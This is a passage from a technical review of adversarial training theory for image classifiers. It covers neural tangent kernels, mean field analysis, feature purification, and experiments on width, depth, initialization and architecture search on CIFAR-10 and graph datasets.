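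The experiments give less direct evidence of degeneration. In most cases, the finite networks' accuracy under attack rose quickly and then fell slowly, as in robust overfitting. But the three-layer fully connected network was still 26.9% accurate under attack at the end of training, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary kernel, so it had not degenerated to the ordinary interpolant. Adv-NTK matched or beat several finite networks at the end of their training, but not at their best point during training. Fu and Wang suggest that the finite networks' nonlinearity provides additional robustness.

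### Why does depth make adversarial training harder?

*Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) studies the early stage of adversarial training without assuming anything about the data. Mean field theory treats the weighted sums in a very wide random layer as Gaussian and tracks their average size from layer to layer. Earlier versions treated one pair of neighbouring layers at a time. Kumano and colleagues extend the method to the whole network and to inputs that depend on the weights, as adversarial inputs do.

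Their network has $L$ trainable layers of width $N$ between two fixed random matrices. The hidden weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and the nonlinearity has slope $u$ for positive sums and $v$ for negative ones. They define the adversarial loss as the largest change in the output,

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_p\le\epsilon}\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|_q,$$

and bound it for every combination of $p$ and $q$ from 1, 2 and $\infty$. Numerical experiments confirmed that the bounds are tight.

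The calculation of typical gradients explains how depth enters. Each layer multiplies the average squared length of a perturbation by

$$\omega=\frac{\sigma_w^2\,(u^2+v^2)}2,$$

so $L$ layers stretch a perturbation by about $\omega^{L/2}$. For the ReLU, $\omega=1$ when $\sigma_w^2=2$, which is He's choice for hidden layers. With an $\ell_2$ attack and the largest output change as the measure ($p=2$, $q=\infty$), the bound does not depend on the input or output dimension.

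Adversarial training reduces $\omega$ below 1. Without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive factor multiplies the adversarial loss by the same factor. Continuous-time gradient descent on this loss therefore reduces each layer's squared norm at a rate of twice the loss. The squared norm starts at $\sigma_w^2N$, so for a loss of order 1 it shrinks by a fraction of about $1/N$ per unit of time.

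In a plain network, these small losses multiply. If $\omega$ falls to 0.95, the squared gradient shrinks to 60% of its original value over 10 layers and to 0.6% over 100. Kumano and colleagues prove that gradients vanish this way in deep, narrow networks without shortcuts, even with careful initialization. Under ordinary training, researchers have used suitable initialization to train plain networks of 10,000 layers.

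In a residual network, each layer adds its result to its input. Even if the weights shrink to zero, the layer still passes its input on, so the gradient does not vanish. Kumano and colleagues prove that such networks are adversarially trainable even without proper initialization.

They also follow the network's capacity, based on the Fisher–Rao norm, which measures how strongly the loss responds when all weights grow in proportion. At training step $t$, it scales as

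$$L-\frac{tL^2}{N}.$$

The estimate of shrinking weights gives the same form. A share of $t/N$ lost in each of $L$ layers reduces a product over all layers by a share of about $tL/N$, and the initial capacity is of order $L$. With all constants set to 1, the values at $t=10$ are:

| Depth | Width 1,000 | Width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 47.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 90 |

By the formula, the deepest network starts with the most capacity at width 1,000 but loses all of it, while at width 10,000 it loses only a tenth. The formula describes early training, while $tL/N$ is small, so the total loss is not a literal prediction. Kumano and colleagues report that in experiments width also strongly affected robustness after full training, which the theory does not cover.

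Fu and Wang's results are consistent with this account. Their adversarially trained finite networks with 8 or 10 fully connected layers scored exactly 10% at both attack radii, as if they gave every image the same label. Vanishing gradients could explain this, but so could unsuitable training settings.

### What does adversarial training change in learned features?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, analysed a two-layer ReLU network that learns features. Their inputs are combinations of a few patterns out of $d$,

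$$x=Mz+\xi,$$

where the columns $M_j$ of $M$ are orthogonal patterns of length 1, $z$ has about $k$ non-zero coordinates, and $\xi$ is noise. The label is the sign of $w^*\cdot z$, where all coordinates of $w^*$ have similar size.

A linear classifier adds up all $d$ patterns. Even without noise, a perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt d$ can change most labels by shifting every pattern slightly. A network can give each pattern its own unit with a threshold of about $1/(2\sqrt k)$, so small shifts in absent patterns have no effect. The network withstands any perturbation much shorter than $1/\sqrt k$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $k=28$, the two lengths are about 0.01 and 0.19, ignoring constants.

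Ordinary training comes close to the second solution. Up to small factors, a typical useful unit ends with the weights

$$w\approx M_j+\frac kd\sum_{j'\ne j}w^*_{j'}M_{j'}.$$

Allen-Zhu and Li call this sum a dense mixture. It accumulates because $Mw^*$ always correlates with the label, so every gradient step adds a little of it. In the example, each extra pattern has a coefficient of only 0.0028, but the mixture has a length of 0.28. An ordinary input contains few patterns, so it overlaps with the mixture by only about 0.0028. A perturbation of length 1 along the mixture overlaps by 0.28, a hundred times as much.

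The trained network therefore classifies new inputs almost perfectly but misclassifies nearly all of them under attack. The theorem holds even with infinitely many training examples and with weight decay. The attack direction $Mw^*$ does not depend on the random starting weights, so the same perturbation also works against networks trained separately. This is similar to the result for clustered data, where ordinary training produces averages of many features.

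Adversarial training then removes the mixtures. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training changes the weights by only a vanishing fraction of their size when it starts from the ordinarily trained network. If the training attack is the fast gradient method, which takes one step along the gradient, the network becomes robust at new inputs to every perturbation of the same length. This result goes further than the convergence theorems, which cover only training inputs and the attack used in training.

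The proof does not show a large gain at practical sizes. The ordinarily trained network fails against perturbations of radius $k^{-(0.5+10c)}$, and the adversarially trained one withstands perturbations of radius $k^{-(0.5+c)}$, for a small constant $c$. With $c=0.001$ and $k=28$, these radii differ by 3%. Allen-Zhu and Li also raise the thresholds by hand during training instead of learning them.

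Experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that the mechanism is more general. In AlexNet and ResNet-34, most units' weights changed direction almost completely during ordinary training but only a little during the adversarial training that followed. After ordinary training, ResNet-34 had over 80% accuracy on unmodified images and 0% under attack. After adversarial training, it had over 65% accuracy on unmodified images and over 42% under attack.

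Another explanation of robust overfitting is based on feature learning. According to Fu and Wang, Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li showed in 2023 that a two-layer convolutional network under adversarial training gradually memorizes the random noise in individual training examples, which makes it hard to classify new attacked inputs.

### What can the tangent kernel not do on the same data?

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the tangent kernel of their network cannot become robust on these data, even when there is no noise and a linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size $k^{-100}$, every function that the linearized network can represent at any width polynomial in $d$ has a robust error of about one half or more, so no training method can make it robust. The adversarially trained network withstands attacks of size about $k^{-1.76}$.

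In the linearized network, the random starting weights determine which units are active, and training cannot change this. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that the linearized network therefore cannot set weak signals to zero, whereas the feature-learning network does so with its thresholds. An attacker can exploit this with many small changes to the input, because the linearized network still adds up their effects.

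This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result that a nearly linearized network can fit attacked training examples. The lower bound concerns new inputs, and a network can memorize a ball around each training input without learning a rule that works on new ones.

The lower bound applies only in extremely high dimension. A linear classifier on these data withstands $\ell_\infty$ attacks smaller than about $1/d$, and the kernel model can approximate linear functions, so the theorem requires $d$ to exceed roughly $k^{100}$, which is about $10^{30}$ even for $k=2$. The theorem proves that learned features can be more robust than the tangent kernel, but it does not quantify the difference for real images.

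## How does the tangent kernel of a finite network change during adversarial training?

The tangent kernel changes a great deal in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then much more slowly, at least while the learning rate stays high. Adversarial training produces a different final kernel than ordinary training does. A new classifier built on that kernel resists attacks even when trained only on unmodified images. Late adversarial training may therefore be close to linear, but with a kernel the network has learned. Theorems about the kernel of the random starting weights do not apply to this stage.

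### Computing the kernel on a sample

A network with $C$ classes has $C$ outputs, and its empirical NTK has an entry for every pair of outputs and every pair of inputs:

$$K_{c,c'}(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f^c(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f^{c'}(x').$$

The full kernel for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would have $2.5\times10^{11}$ entries, each a product of two gradients with over a million coordinates, so researchers use a small sample. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (*Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, 2022) and Li, Li and colleagues (*Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, 2023) took 500 training images, with equal numbers from each class. They averaged the $C$ kernels with $c=c'$ into a single 500 by 500 matrix. Tsilivis and Kempe followed one batch of 250 CIFAR-10 images.

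Under adversarial training, one also has to choose whether to compute the kernel on unmodified or attacked images. The network trains on $x_i+\delta_i$, so the output at an unmodified image $x$ changes according to $K(x,x_i+\delta_i)$. Li and colleagues prove that this nearly equals $K(x,x_i)$ when $\delta_i$ is small, random and independent of the image and the weights. A real attack depends on both, so the theorem does not cover it. In their experiments, they computed the kernel on both kinds of image.

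### Four ways to follow the kernel

- **Kernel distance** compares the directions of two kernel matrices:
$$S(K_1,K_2)=1-\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(K_1^\top K_2)}{\|K_1\|_F\,\|K_2\|_F}.$$
- **Alignment** with a label vector $y$ is $y^\top Ky/(\|K\|_F\|y\|^2)$, or one minus the distance between $K$ and $yy^\top$. With many classes, $y$ has a 1 for each image of one class and 0 elsewhere. Specialization compares how well a class's own kernel aligns with its labels to the average over all $C$ kernels. A value of 1 means that the class kernels have not specialized.
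- **Effective rank** is $\exp(-\sum_ip_i\ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. It runs from 1, when one eigenvector dominates, to the number of images, when all eigenvalues are equal.
- **Concentration** is the share of $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ that comes from the largest eigenvalues, for example the top 20.

The earlier kernel for two similar inputs, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, has a distance of 0.26 from the identity matrix and an effective rank of 1.2. Its top eigenvector accounts for 99.7% of its squared norm. Its alignment with the labels is 0.999 when the two labels are equal and 0.05 when they are opposite.

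Doubling every entry of a kernel changes none of these measures, so one has to track the kernel's size separately.

### How quickly does the kernel settle?

Loo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs, with three runs per setting and $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 4/255. Under both ordinary and adversarial training, the tangent kernel came close to its final state within about 30 epochs, but the two final kernels differed. When they switched from ordinary to adversarial training after 50 epochs, the kernel changed again, but much less than at the start. They infer that the kernel from ordinary training is closer to the one from adversarial training than to the initial kernel. With attacks of 8/255, the kernel from adversarial training took longer to settle and ended slightly further from the one from ordinary training.

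One way to see what a kernel responds to is to search for images whose weight gradients line up with each of its top four eigenvectors. For the initial kernel, these images looked like noise. After ordinary training, they showed some outlines of objects, and after adversarial training, they clearly belonged to different classes.

Tsilivis and Kempe found a larger difference in timing. They trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at a fixed learning rate, with attacks of size 8/255. Under adversarial training, the kernel moved further from its initial state, but its direction stopped changing and its norm stopped growing after a few epochs. Under ordinary training, the norm kept growing and ended orders of magnitude larger. They suggest that a robust network needs a stricter criterion for treating two images as similar. Results on MNIST were similar.

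The adversarial kernel also had a larger share of its squared norm in the top 20 eigenvectors. If the top eigenvectors are the robust ones, as they tended to be for fixed infinite-width kernels, the network comes to rely more on robust features. However, Tsilivis and Kempe did not test the robustness of each learned eigenvector, so the link between eigenvalue and robustness is extrapolated from the fixed kernels. The top eigenvectors also rotated substantially, more than under ordinary training, so the network changed its initial features as well as reweighting them.

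Loo and colleagues report a higher effective rank after adversarial training, which sounds like the opposite of higher concentration. Both can be true, because concentration squares the eigenvalues and almost ignores small ones. Compare two kernels on 500 images:

| Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Share in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 equal to 10, the rest 0 | 50 | 40% |
| 20 equal to 10, the rest 0.5 | 225 | 94% |

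The second kernel is higher on both measures. The two papers also used different networks and attack sizes, so this shows only that their findings are compatible.

### Freezing the kernel and training on top of it

Loo and colleagues tested whether the change in the kernel is what makes a network robust by training in two stages. They first trained the network itself for $t$ epochs, with or without attacks, reaching weights $\theta_t$. Then they replaced it with its linearization around $\theta_t$, which fixes the kernel at its state after epoch $t$, and trained that for another 100 epochs. In a second version, which they call centred training, they dropped the first-stage output $f(x;\theta_t)$ from the linearization, so the classifier starts from zero output and the first stage can influence it only through the kernel. If the second stage of this version uses only unmodified images, any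 robustness must come from the kernel.

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 test images, without an attack and under projected gradient descent at 4/255. Every row except the last uses centred training.

| Kernel frozen after | Second stage | Unmodified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | ordinary | 34.1% | 0.0% |
| no training | adversarial | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| 100 ordinary epochs | ordinary | 85.1% | 41.4% |
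| 100 ordinary epochs | adversarial | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| 10 adversarial epochs | ordinary | 81.7% | 62.1% |
| 100 adversarial epochs | ordinary | 79.7% | 55.5% |
| 100 adversarial epochs | adversarial | 81.2% | 57.5% |
| never (usual adversarial training) | none | 81.6% | 51.8% |

A classifier that used the adversarial kernel was more robust than the adversarially trained network, although the second stage of its training included no attacks. Its robust accuracy was 27.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 24.4% for the network, and 49.2% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 35.8%.

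Even the kernel from ordinary training gave 41.4% accuracy under attack, although the network it came from had no robust accuracy at all. The training equation for squared loss may explain this difference, because the kernel at each moment changes the output in proportion to the remaining errors. Early in training, the errors are large and the kernel is not robust. By about epoch 30, the network has nearly fitted its data, so its more robust kernel contributes little. Loo and colleagues confirmed that linearized training started after epoch 30 adds very little to the output. Centred training discards the early contribution and fits the data again with the late kernel.

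They have no clear explanation for the 76.2% in the fourth row. They suggest that a network may do better if it learns the broad structure of the task before local robustness, or that adversarial training is more stable when the features are fixed.

### How reliable are these accuracies?

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robustness, because a better attack might find perturbations that the original attack missed. Loo and colleagues warn that projected gradient descent was designed to fool ordinary networks and is unproven against linearized ones. They also found that adversarial examples made for the centred classifiers fooled fully trained networks far less often than those made for ordinary or linearized networks. They conclude that the centred classifiers use different features, but the attacks on those classifiers may have been weak, which would also make the examples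 transfer badly. Testing with attacks that do not use gradients would help distinguish these explanations.

The comparison with standard adversarial training also favors the frozen kernels. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 55.2% on CIFAR-10 under attacks of 8/255, using a variant of adversarial training that avoids robust overfitting. That is higher than the 51.8% in the table, which is for attacks half as large. Loo and colleagues say they did not tune their training settings. The 41.4% figure is also uncertain because it has a spread of almost 10 points over three runs.

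The comparison between untrained and trained kernels is more reliable, because accuracy on unmodified images, which does not depend on the attack, rose from 34.1% to 85.1%.

### A small change in the kernel can matter

If a kernel has nearly stopped changing, one might expect normal training and linearized training to give nearly the same classifier. Loo and colleagues checked this from a network with 10 epochs of adversarial training. They subtracted the network's output at that point and continued with ordinary training on unmodified images, with the kernel either frozen or free to change:

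| Second stage | Kernel distance moved | Unmodified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| linearized | 0 | 81.7% | 62.1% |
| normal, learning rate 0.0001 | 0.014 | 82.1% | 45.0% |
| normal, learning rate 0.01 | 0.029 | 82.2% | 44.4% |

A distance of 0.014 corresponds to an angle of about 10 degrees between the two kernel matrices. At that distance, accuracy on unmodified images was the same, but accuracy under attack was 17 points lower. The linear approximation therefore predicts accuracy on unmodified images much better than it predicts robustness, unless the attack works less well on linearized networks.

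One reason may be that the distance compares kernel values only between sampled training images. Robustness depends on how fast $K(x,x_i)$ changes as $x$ moves, and two kernels can have similar values at the training images but different slopes. A flat curve of kernel distance over time is therefore weak evidence that robustness has stopped changing.

Tsilivis and Kempe also linearized their CIFAR-10 network, after 0, 25 and 50 epochs, but kept the network's output at that point and continued adversarial training. Training seemed to stagnate compared with training the full network, but it did not collapse. The earlier they linearized, the larger the gap between accuracy with and without attacks.

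### What happens when the learning rate falls?

Li and colleagues tracked the tangent kernel of ResNet-18 over 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with attacks of size 8/255. They cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150, a common schedule for adversarial training. The kernel changed quickly for about 10 epochs and then hardly at all until epoch 100. After the first cut, it changed sharply again and kept changing until training ended. Loo and colleagues stopped at 100 epochs, and Tsilivis and Kempe kept the learning rate fixed, so neither study could have seen this second period of change.

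Effective rank was also a less reliable sign of robustness in the longer runs. It was higher for robust networks during the first 100 epochs, but by the end it was similar for ordinary training, adversarial training and single-step adversarial training. The variant that avoids robust overfitting had a lower effective rank than all three. Specialization was a better sign of robustness, but only on attacked images, where values close to 1 went with greater robustness.

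The two papers disagree about the kernels early in training. Li and colleagues find that the training methods they compared produce the same kernel until the learning rate falls, whereas Loo and colleagues find an early difference. Attack size does not explain the disagreement. The difference grew with attack size in Loo and colleagues' experiments, so we would have expected Li and colleagues, who used the larger attack, to find a larger difference. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as the same kernel, since a kernel distance of 0.014 can accompany a large difference in robustness.

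A more direct test is to leave out the early attacks. Li and colleagues trained on unmodified images up to a chosen epoch and adversarially from there to epoch 200. With the variant that avoids robust overfitting, the CIFAR-10 results were as follows, where AutoAttack is a standard combination of stronger attacks:

| Attacks start after epoch | Training time | Unmodified | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
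|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,000 s | 81.9% | 55.2% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 11,500 s | 81.2% | 54.2% | 49.0% |
| 140 | 8,900 s | 81.4% | 52.8% | 47.2% |
| 150 | 8,250 s | 77.3% | 49.4% | 43.6% |
| 160 | 7,600 s | 78.3% | 49.6% | 43.2% |

Attacks during the first 100 epochs added only 1.5 points of accuracy under AutoAttack. Ordinary training therefore gives adversarial training a good starting point. This agrees with the frozen-kernel results but does not depend on attacking a linearized network. Accuracy drops when the attacks start after the second cut in the learning rate, perhaps because the smaller steps no longer change the kernel enough or because 50 epochs of adversarial training are too few.

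The starting weights also affect the learned kernel. Li and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian, a truncated Gaussian or a uniform distribution. Accuracy and the timing of the kernel's changes were similar in all cases, but the final kernels differed. Two networks can thus be about equally robust with different kernels. The experiment did not systematically vary the scale of the weights, which is the subject of the theory of initialization.

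### Batch normalization and single-step attacks

ResNet-18 contains batch normalization layers, which the theorems in this field almost always leave out. During training, these layers subtract each channel's mean over the current batch and divide by its standard deviation. At test time, they instead use running averages collected during training.

Li and colleagues removed the running averages, so that the layers always used the current batch's statistics. Accuracy on unmodified images hardly changed, but accuracy on attacked test images was clearly lower. The kernels on attacked images were also less aligned with the labels. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the error from using batch statistics. Because the bound is a sum of positive terms, it stays above zero even when the batch and the whole dataset have identical statistics, so it does not explain the result.

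Loo and colleagues kept the running averages fixed in their second stage, because changing them also changes the kernel. When they let the averages change during linearized training, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 30.8% on unmodified images and from 62.1% to 19.5% under attack, although the kernel distance was only 0.0012. Robustness in these networks thus depends on quantities that are not trained weights.

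Single-step adversarial training can suddenly lose its robustness on test images, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. This failure is also visible in the kernel. Li and colleagues found that the kernel's alignment on attacked images had the same disordered pattern after single-step training as after ordinary training. On MNIST, Tsilivis and Kempe found that single-step training left the kernel less concentrated in its top eigenvectors than ordinary training did. Li and colleagues caused a similar failure by applying the same random rotation or other augmentation to every image in a batch, and prevented it by adding different noise to each image.

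### Which theorems apply to a learned kernel?

If the kernel stays fixed after time $t_0$ and the network then fits a fixed set of inputs exactly under squared loss, the final function follows the formula for lazy training, with the random starting function and kernel replaced by the learned ones at $t_0$. Results that hold for any fixed kernel still apply. Gradient descent learns the directions with large eigenvalues first, and the linearized model has only one possible end point once all training errors are zero, which is the basis of Fu and Wang's theory of robust overfitting.

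Results that calculate the kernel from random weights do not carry over to a learned kernel. The theorem of Wang and colleagues on lazy networks relies on the random initial slope. Allen-Zhu and Li's lower bound relies on random weights to determine which units are open. The smoothness that Hou and colleagues use is a property of the infinite-width kernel. Bombari and colleagues' lower bound for random features also requires label noise that is independent of the kernel, but a learned kernel has already been fitted to the same noisy labels.

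Experiments also show that the two kernels have different weaknesses. In the lazily trained two-layer networks of Tsilivis and Kempe, attacks computed from the initial kernel worked as well as attacks computed from the networks themselves. But in the ResNet-18 networks of Loo and colleagues, adversarial examples made for a classifier on the initial kernel did not transfer to the fully trained network at all.

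It is unclear how the change in the kernel depends on the network's size. Lazy-training theory predicts that this change shrinks as the width grows, but these three papers measured it during adversarial training only in ResNet-18 and smaller convolutional networks, on images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. None of them varied the width or depth to test the prediction.

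## Which predictions hold for adversarially trained networks of practical size?

Wider adversarially trained networks are generally more robust, provided that training also puts more weight on resisting attacks. Adding depth to a residual network improves robustness in the early layers but reduces it in the last ones, a pattern that the layer-by-layer bounds do not predict. No controlled experiment seems to have tested the effect of the variance of the initial weights in adversarially trained image classifiers. Few of the theorems have clearly failed, because the networks in these experiments came nowhere near meeting the theorems' conditions.

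### Do wider networks resist attacks less?

In 2020, Wu and colleagues tested their prediction that width increases vulnerability. They used WideResNet-34, a 34-layer residual network, and multiplied its number of channels by 1, 5 or 10. At these widths, its widest layers have 64, 320 and 640 channels, and the whole network has roughly 0.5, 12 and 46 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that minimizes the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times a penalty on how much an attack changes the output. They tested it against 20 steps of projected gradient descent, with perturbations of at most 8/255.

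| $\lambda$ | Width factor | Unmodified accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Stable images | Attacked ÷ unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 76.3% | 47.8% | 69.3% | 63% |
| 6 | 5 | 84.4% | 54.5% | 68.3% | 64% |
| 6 | 10 | 84.9% | 54.2% | 67.3% | 64% |
| 18 | 1 | 70.1% | 47.0% | 74.6% | 67% |
| 18 | 5 | 80.0% | 55.4% | 73.8% | 69% |
| 18 | 10 | 82.2% | 56.4% | 72.0% | 69% |

The share of "stable" images, those whose predicted label the attack does not change, fell as width increased at every $\lambda$. Wu and colleagues concluded that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations.

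However, a misclassified image that keeps its wrong label also counts as stable. At $\lambda=6$, widening the network from factor 1 to factor 10 raised the share of images that were both correct and stable by 6.4 points and lowered the share that were wrong but stable by 8.5 points. Among correctly classified images, the share that withstood the attack did not fall with width (last column of the table, calculated from the published averages). Under TRADES, stability therefore dropped because the wider networks made fewer mistakes.

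With standard adversarial training and $\lambda=1$, the share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack fell from 62% at width factor 1 to 59% at width factor 10. Part of this drop may come from a change in which images are included, since the images that only the wider network classifies correctly are probably harder and closer to the decision boundary.

Wu and colleagues also tracked the largest loss gradient during each attack. It was generally larger in wider networks, as their theory predicts. They did not test whether it grew as the square root of the width, which would mean a 3.2-fold increase over this range. The loss gradient depends on both the network's confidence and its steepness.

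Wider networks needed a larger $\lambda$. The best values for the three widths, from narrowest to widest, were 9, 12 and 18. Earlier researchers had tuned $\lambda$ on small networks and reused it on large ones, which lowered the widest network's accuracy under attack by 2.25 points and made it look slightly less robust than the middle one.

Wu and colleagues proposed Width Adjusted Regularization to avoid tuning $\lambda$ separately for every width. The method first finds the best $\lambda$ for a small network and records the ratio of the ordinary loss to the penalty at the end of training. While training a wider network, it raises $\lambda$ when the ratio is below the recorded value and lowers $\lambda$ when the ratio is above it. For width factor 10, it chose $\lambda=16.4$, and the network reached 56.5% accuracy under attack. This took 50 GPU hours, compared with 192 for a manual search.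 Under the stronger AutoAttack, the network reached 54.7%, compared with 53.1% for the published TRADES model of the same size.

### Where does extra depth help?

Huang and colleagues varied the depth of the same kind of network in 2021. WideResNet-34-10, which has width factor 10, has three stages of five residual blocks, with two convolutional layers per block. They adversarially trained 125 networks on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage. The attack was again 20 steps of projected gradient descent within 8/255.

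Removing blocks from either of the first two stages made the network less robust, but removing them from the last stage made it more robust. The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and reached about 54% accuracy under attack, compared with about 52% for the standard network, which ranked 45th. The best network had half as many weights (22 million) but more layers (38 instead of 34), so greater depth did not by itself reduce robustness.

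Narrowing the last stage worked as well as shortening it. With width factors of 10, 10 and 4, the network had 17 million weights and 55.0% accuracy under attack. But removing the last stage entirely lowered this accuracy by 2 points relative to the standard network.

A block in the last stage has 16 times as many weights as one in the first, because it has four times as many channels. The total number of weights therefore mostly reflects the size of the last stage, which helps explain why some networks with 20 million weights were more robust than others with over 80 million. When Huang and colleagues scaled all three stages of the 10-10-4 network together, accuracy under attack did rise with size, by 3.2 points between 1.1 and 4.3 million weights but by only 0.4 points between 17 and 68 million.

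At about 67 million weights, the reshaped network beat the standard shape by 2.3 points under projected gradient descent but by only 0.9 under AutoAttack. With TRADES, the gain under AutoAttack was 1.6 points. Huang and colleagues also picked the best of the 125 networks by test accuracy, which favours lucky runs. But the same reshaping rule gave small gains for other architectures, including VGG and DenseNet.

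They explained the result with their upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which multiplies one factor per layer. For a convolutional layer with 3 by 3 filters, $W$ input and output channels and feature maps of $r$ by $r$ positions, the factor is

$$\big(r\sqrt W+(r-2)\sqrt W\big)\,\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weights. He initialization sets $\sigma=\sqrt{2/(9W)}$, so the number of channels cancels. The three stages have $r=32$, 16 and 8, which gives factors of about 29, 14 and 7. By this bound, one should remove layers from the first stage and gain almost nothing by narrowing any stage. The experiments found the opposite on both counts.

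Huang and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant of trained networks from the largest output change that an attack caused. Narrowing the first stage lowered the estimate for that stage but not for the whole network. They attribute the difference to interactions between distant layers, which a bound on neighbouring pairs of layers does not account for.

Kumano and colleagues' theory fits better. It predicts that depth obstructs adversarial training in narrow networks without shortcuts, so this prediction does not cover residual networks, which have them. But the theory does not explain why the last stage should differ from the first two.

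### Do smaller starting weights help?

The main experiments on starting variance concern graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's own features and those of its neighbours. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, bound how much an attack of size $\epsilon$ on the node features can change the output after $t$ training epochs. For an ordinary network with $T$ layers, the bound is

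$$\epsilon\prod_{i=1}^T\Big(2^t\,\|W_0^{(i)}\|+2^{t+1}\,\|W_*^{(i)}\|\Big),$$

where $W_0^{(i)}$ are the starting weights of layer $i$ and $W_*^{(i)}$ the weights at the optimum that training approaches. The factor $2^t$ arises because a gradient step of the allowed size can at most double the distance to the optimum.

The bound increases with the starting weights, but it is far too loose to predict anything. After the 300 epochs in Ennadir and colleagues' experiments, the factors of $2^t$ alone multiply to more than $10^{180}$ for two layers. They note that $2^t$ can be replaced by a smaller factor that depends on the learning rate.

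Their experiments are better evidence. They trained two-layer graph networks with 16 hidden units on two citation datasets, Cora and CiteSeer, repeating each run 10 times. The attacks added or removed up to 40% of the links. A larger starting variance made the attacks more successful, with differences of 5 to 15 points when the attacker could change 30% or 40% of the links. On MNIST, several standard initializations gave similar accuracy on unmodified images, but under projected gradient descent with $\epsilon=0.1$, the best and worst differed by about 60 points.

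All these networks were trained in the ordinary way with the cross-entropy loss. Random slopes left over from initialization in directions where the data do not vary could explain the results, since the bound on these slopes in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) falls as the starting weights get smaller. Adversarial training could remove such slopes, because its attacks can move inputs in those directions.

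For adversarially trained image models, the available evidence concerns aspects of the starting weights other than their scale. Li and colleagues varied the distribution of the weights. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) found that adversarial training at a large attack radius can succeed if it starts from a network that is already robust at a smaller radius. Those weights contain learned features, so their benefit is little evidence of how the scale of random starting weights affects robustness.

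Batch normalization would complicate a proper test. If a layer's output goes directly into batch normalization, multiplying the layer's weights by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged but divides the gradient for those weights by $c$, so the relative change in the weights at each training step is multiplied by $1/c^2$. For such a layer, switching from He to LeCun initialization acts like doubling the learning rate at the start of training.

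### Can the tangent kernel pick robust architectures?

In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that studied width, tested kernel theory on many architectures. They adversarially trained 6,466 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, with three random seeds each, using about 107,000 GPU hours. The networks differ in which operations connect the parts of a repeated building block, such as a convolution, a shortcut or no connection at all, so the benchmark does not vary width and depth separately.

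For two-class problems, they also prove a bound on the error under attack. With pure adversarial training on $N$ examples, it is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^2\,y^\top\tilde K^{-1}y}{N}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, plus a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. Here $y$ contains the labels, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\tilde K$ is the tangent kernel of the untrained network, computed on training images attacked twice in succession. The main term is at most $L/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\tilde K$. This suggests choosing architectures with a large $\lambda_{\min}$ before training any of them.

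On CIFAR-10, the search methods found networks with these accuracies under projected gradient descent at 8/255:

| Search method | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Best architecture in the benchmark | 48.2% |
| Local search, using accuracy under attack | 48.1% |
| KNAS, a kernel score without training | 47.2% |
| EigenNAS, a kernel score without training | 47.1% |
| Random search, using accuracy under attack | 47.1% |
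| NASI, another method without training | 37.9% |

Matching random search without training any network is useful, because random search looked up the results of 150 trained networks and kept the best. Kernels computed on attacked images also ranked the architectures better than kernels computed on unmodified images.

This success does not confirm the theorem, because the scores do not measure $\lambda_{\min}$. KNAS uses the Frobenius norm of the kernel on 50 images, which depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues. In the earlier example with two training inputs, raising their similarity from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the norm from 1.90 to 1.99 but reduces the smallest eigenvalue from 0.1 to 0.01. Networks with many active connections may score higher. They were also more robust in a separate test, where the best architecture with no missing connections reached 48.3% accuracy under attack, compared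 with 31.9% for the best with four of its six connections missing.

In the benchmark, robustness after ordinary training was also a poor predictor of robustness after adversarial training, with a rank correlation of only 0.38 under projected gradient descent at 8/255. Accuracy on unmodified images after ordinary training was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The architectures that a theorem identifies as more robust after ordinary training may therefore not be the more robust ones after adversarial training.

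### What have newer experiments added?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 compared larger robust models without separating the effects of width and depth. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compares a ResNet-50 with a WideResNet-70-16, which has about 270 million weights, on CIFAR-10. The differences between the two architectures were much smaller than the difference between ordinary and adversarial training. The two adversarially trained models also had different training settings, so their remaining differences may not be due to size.

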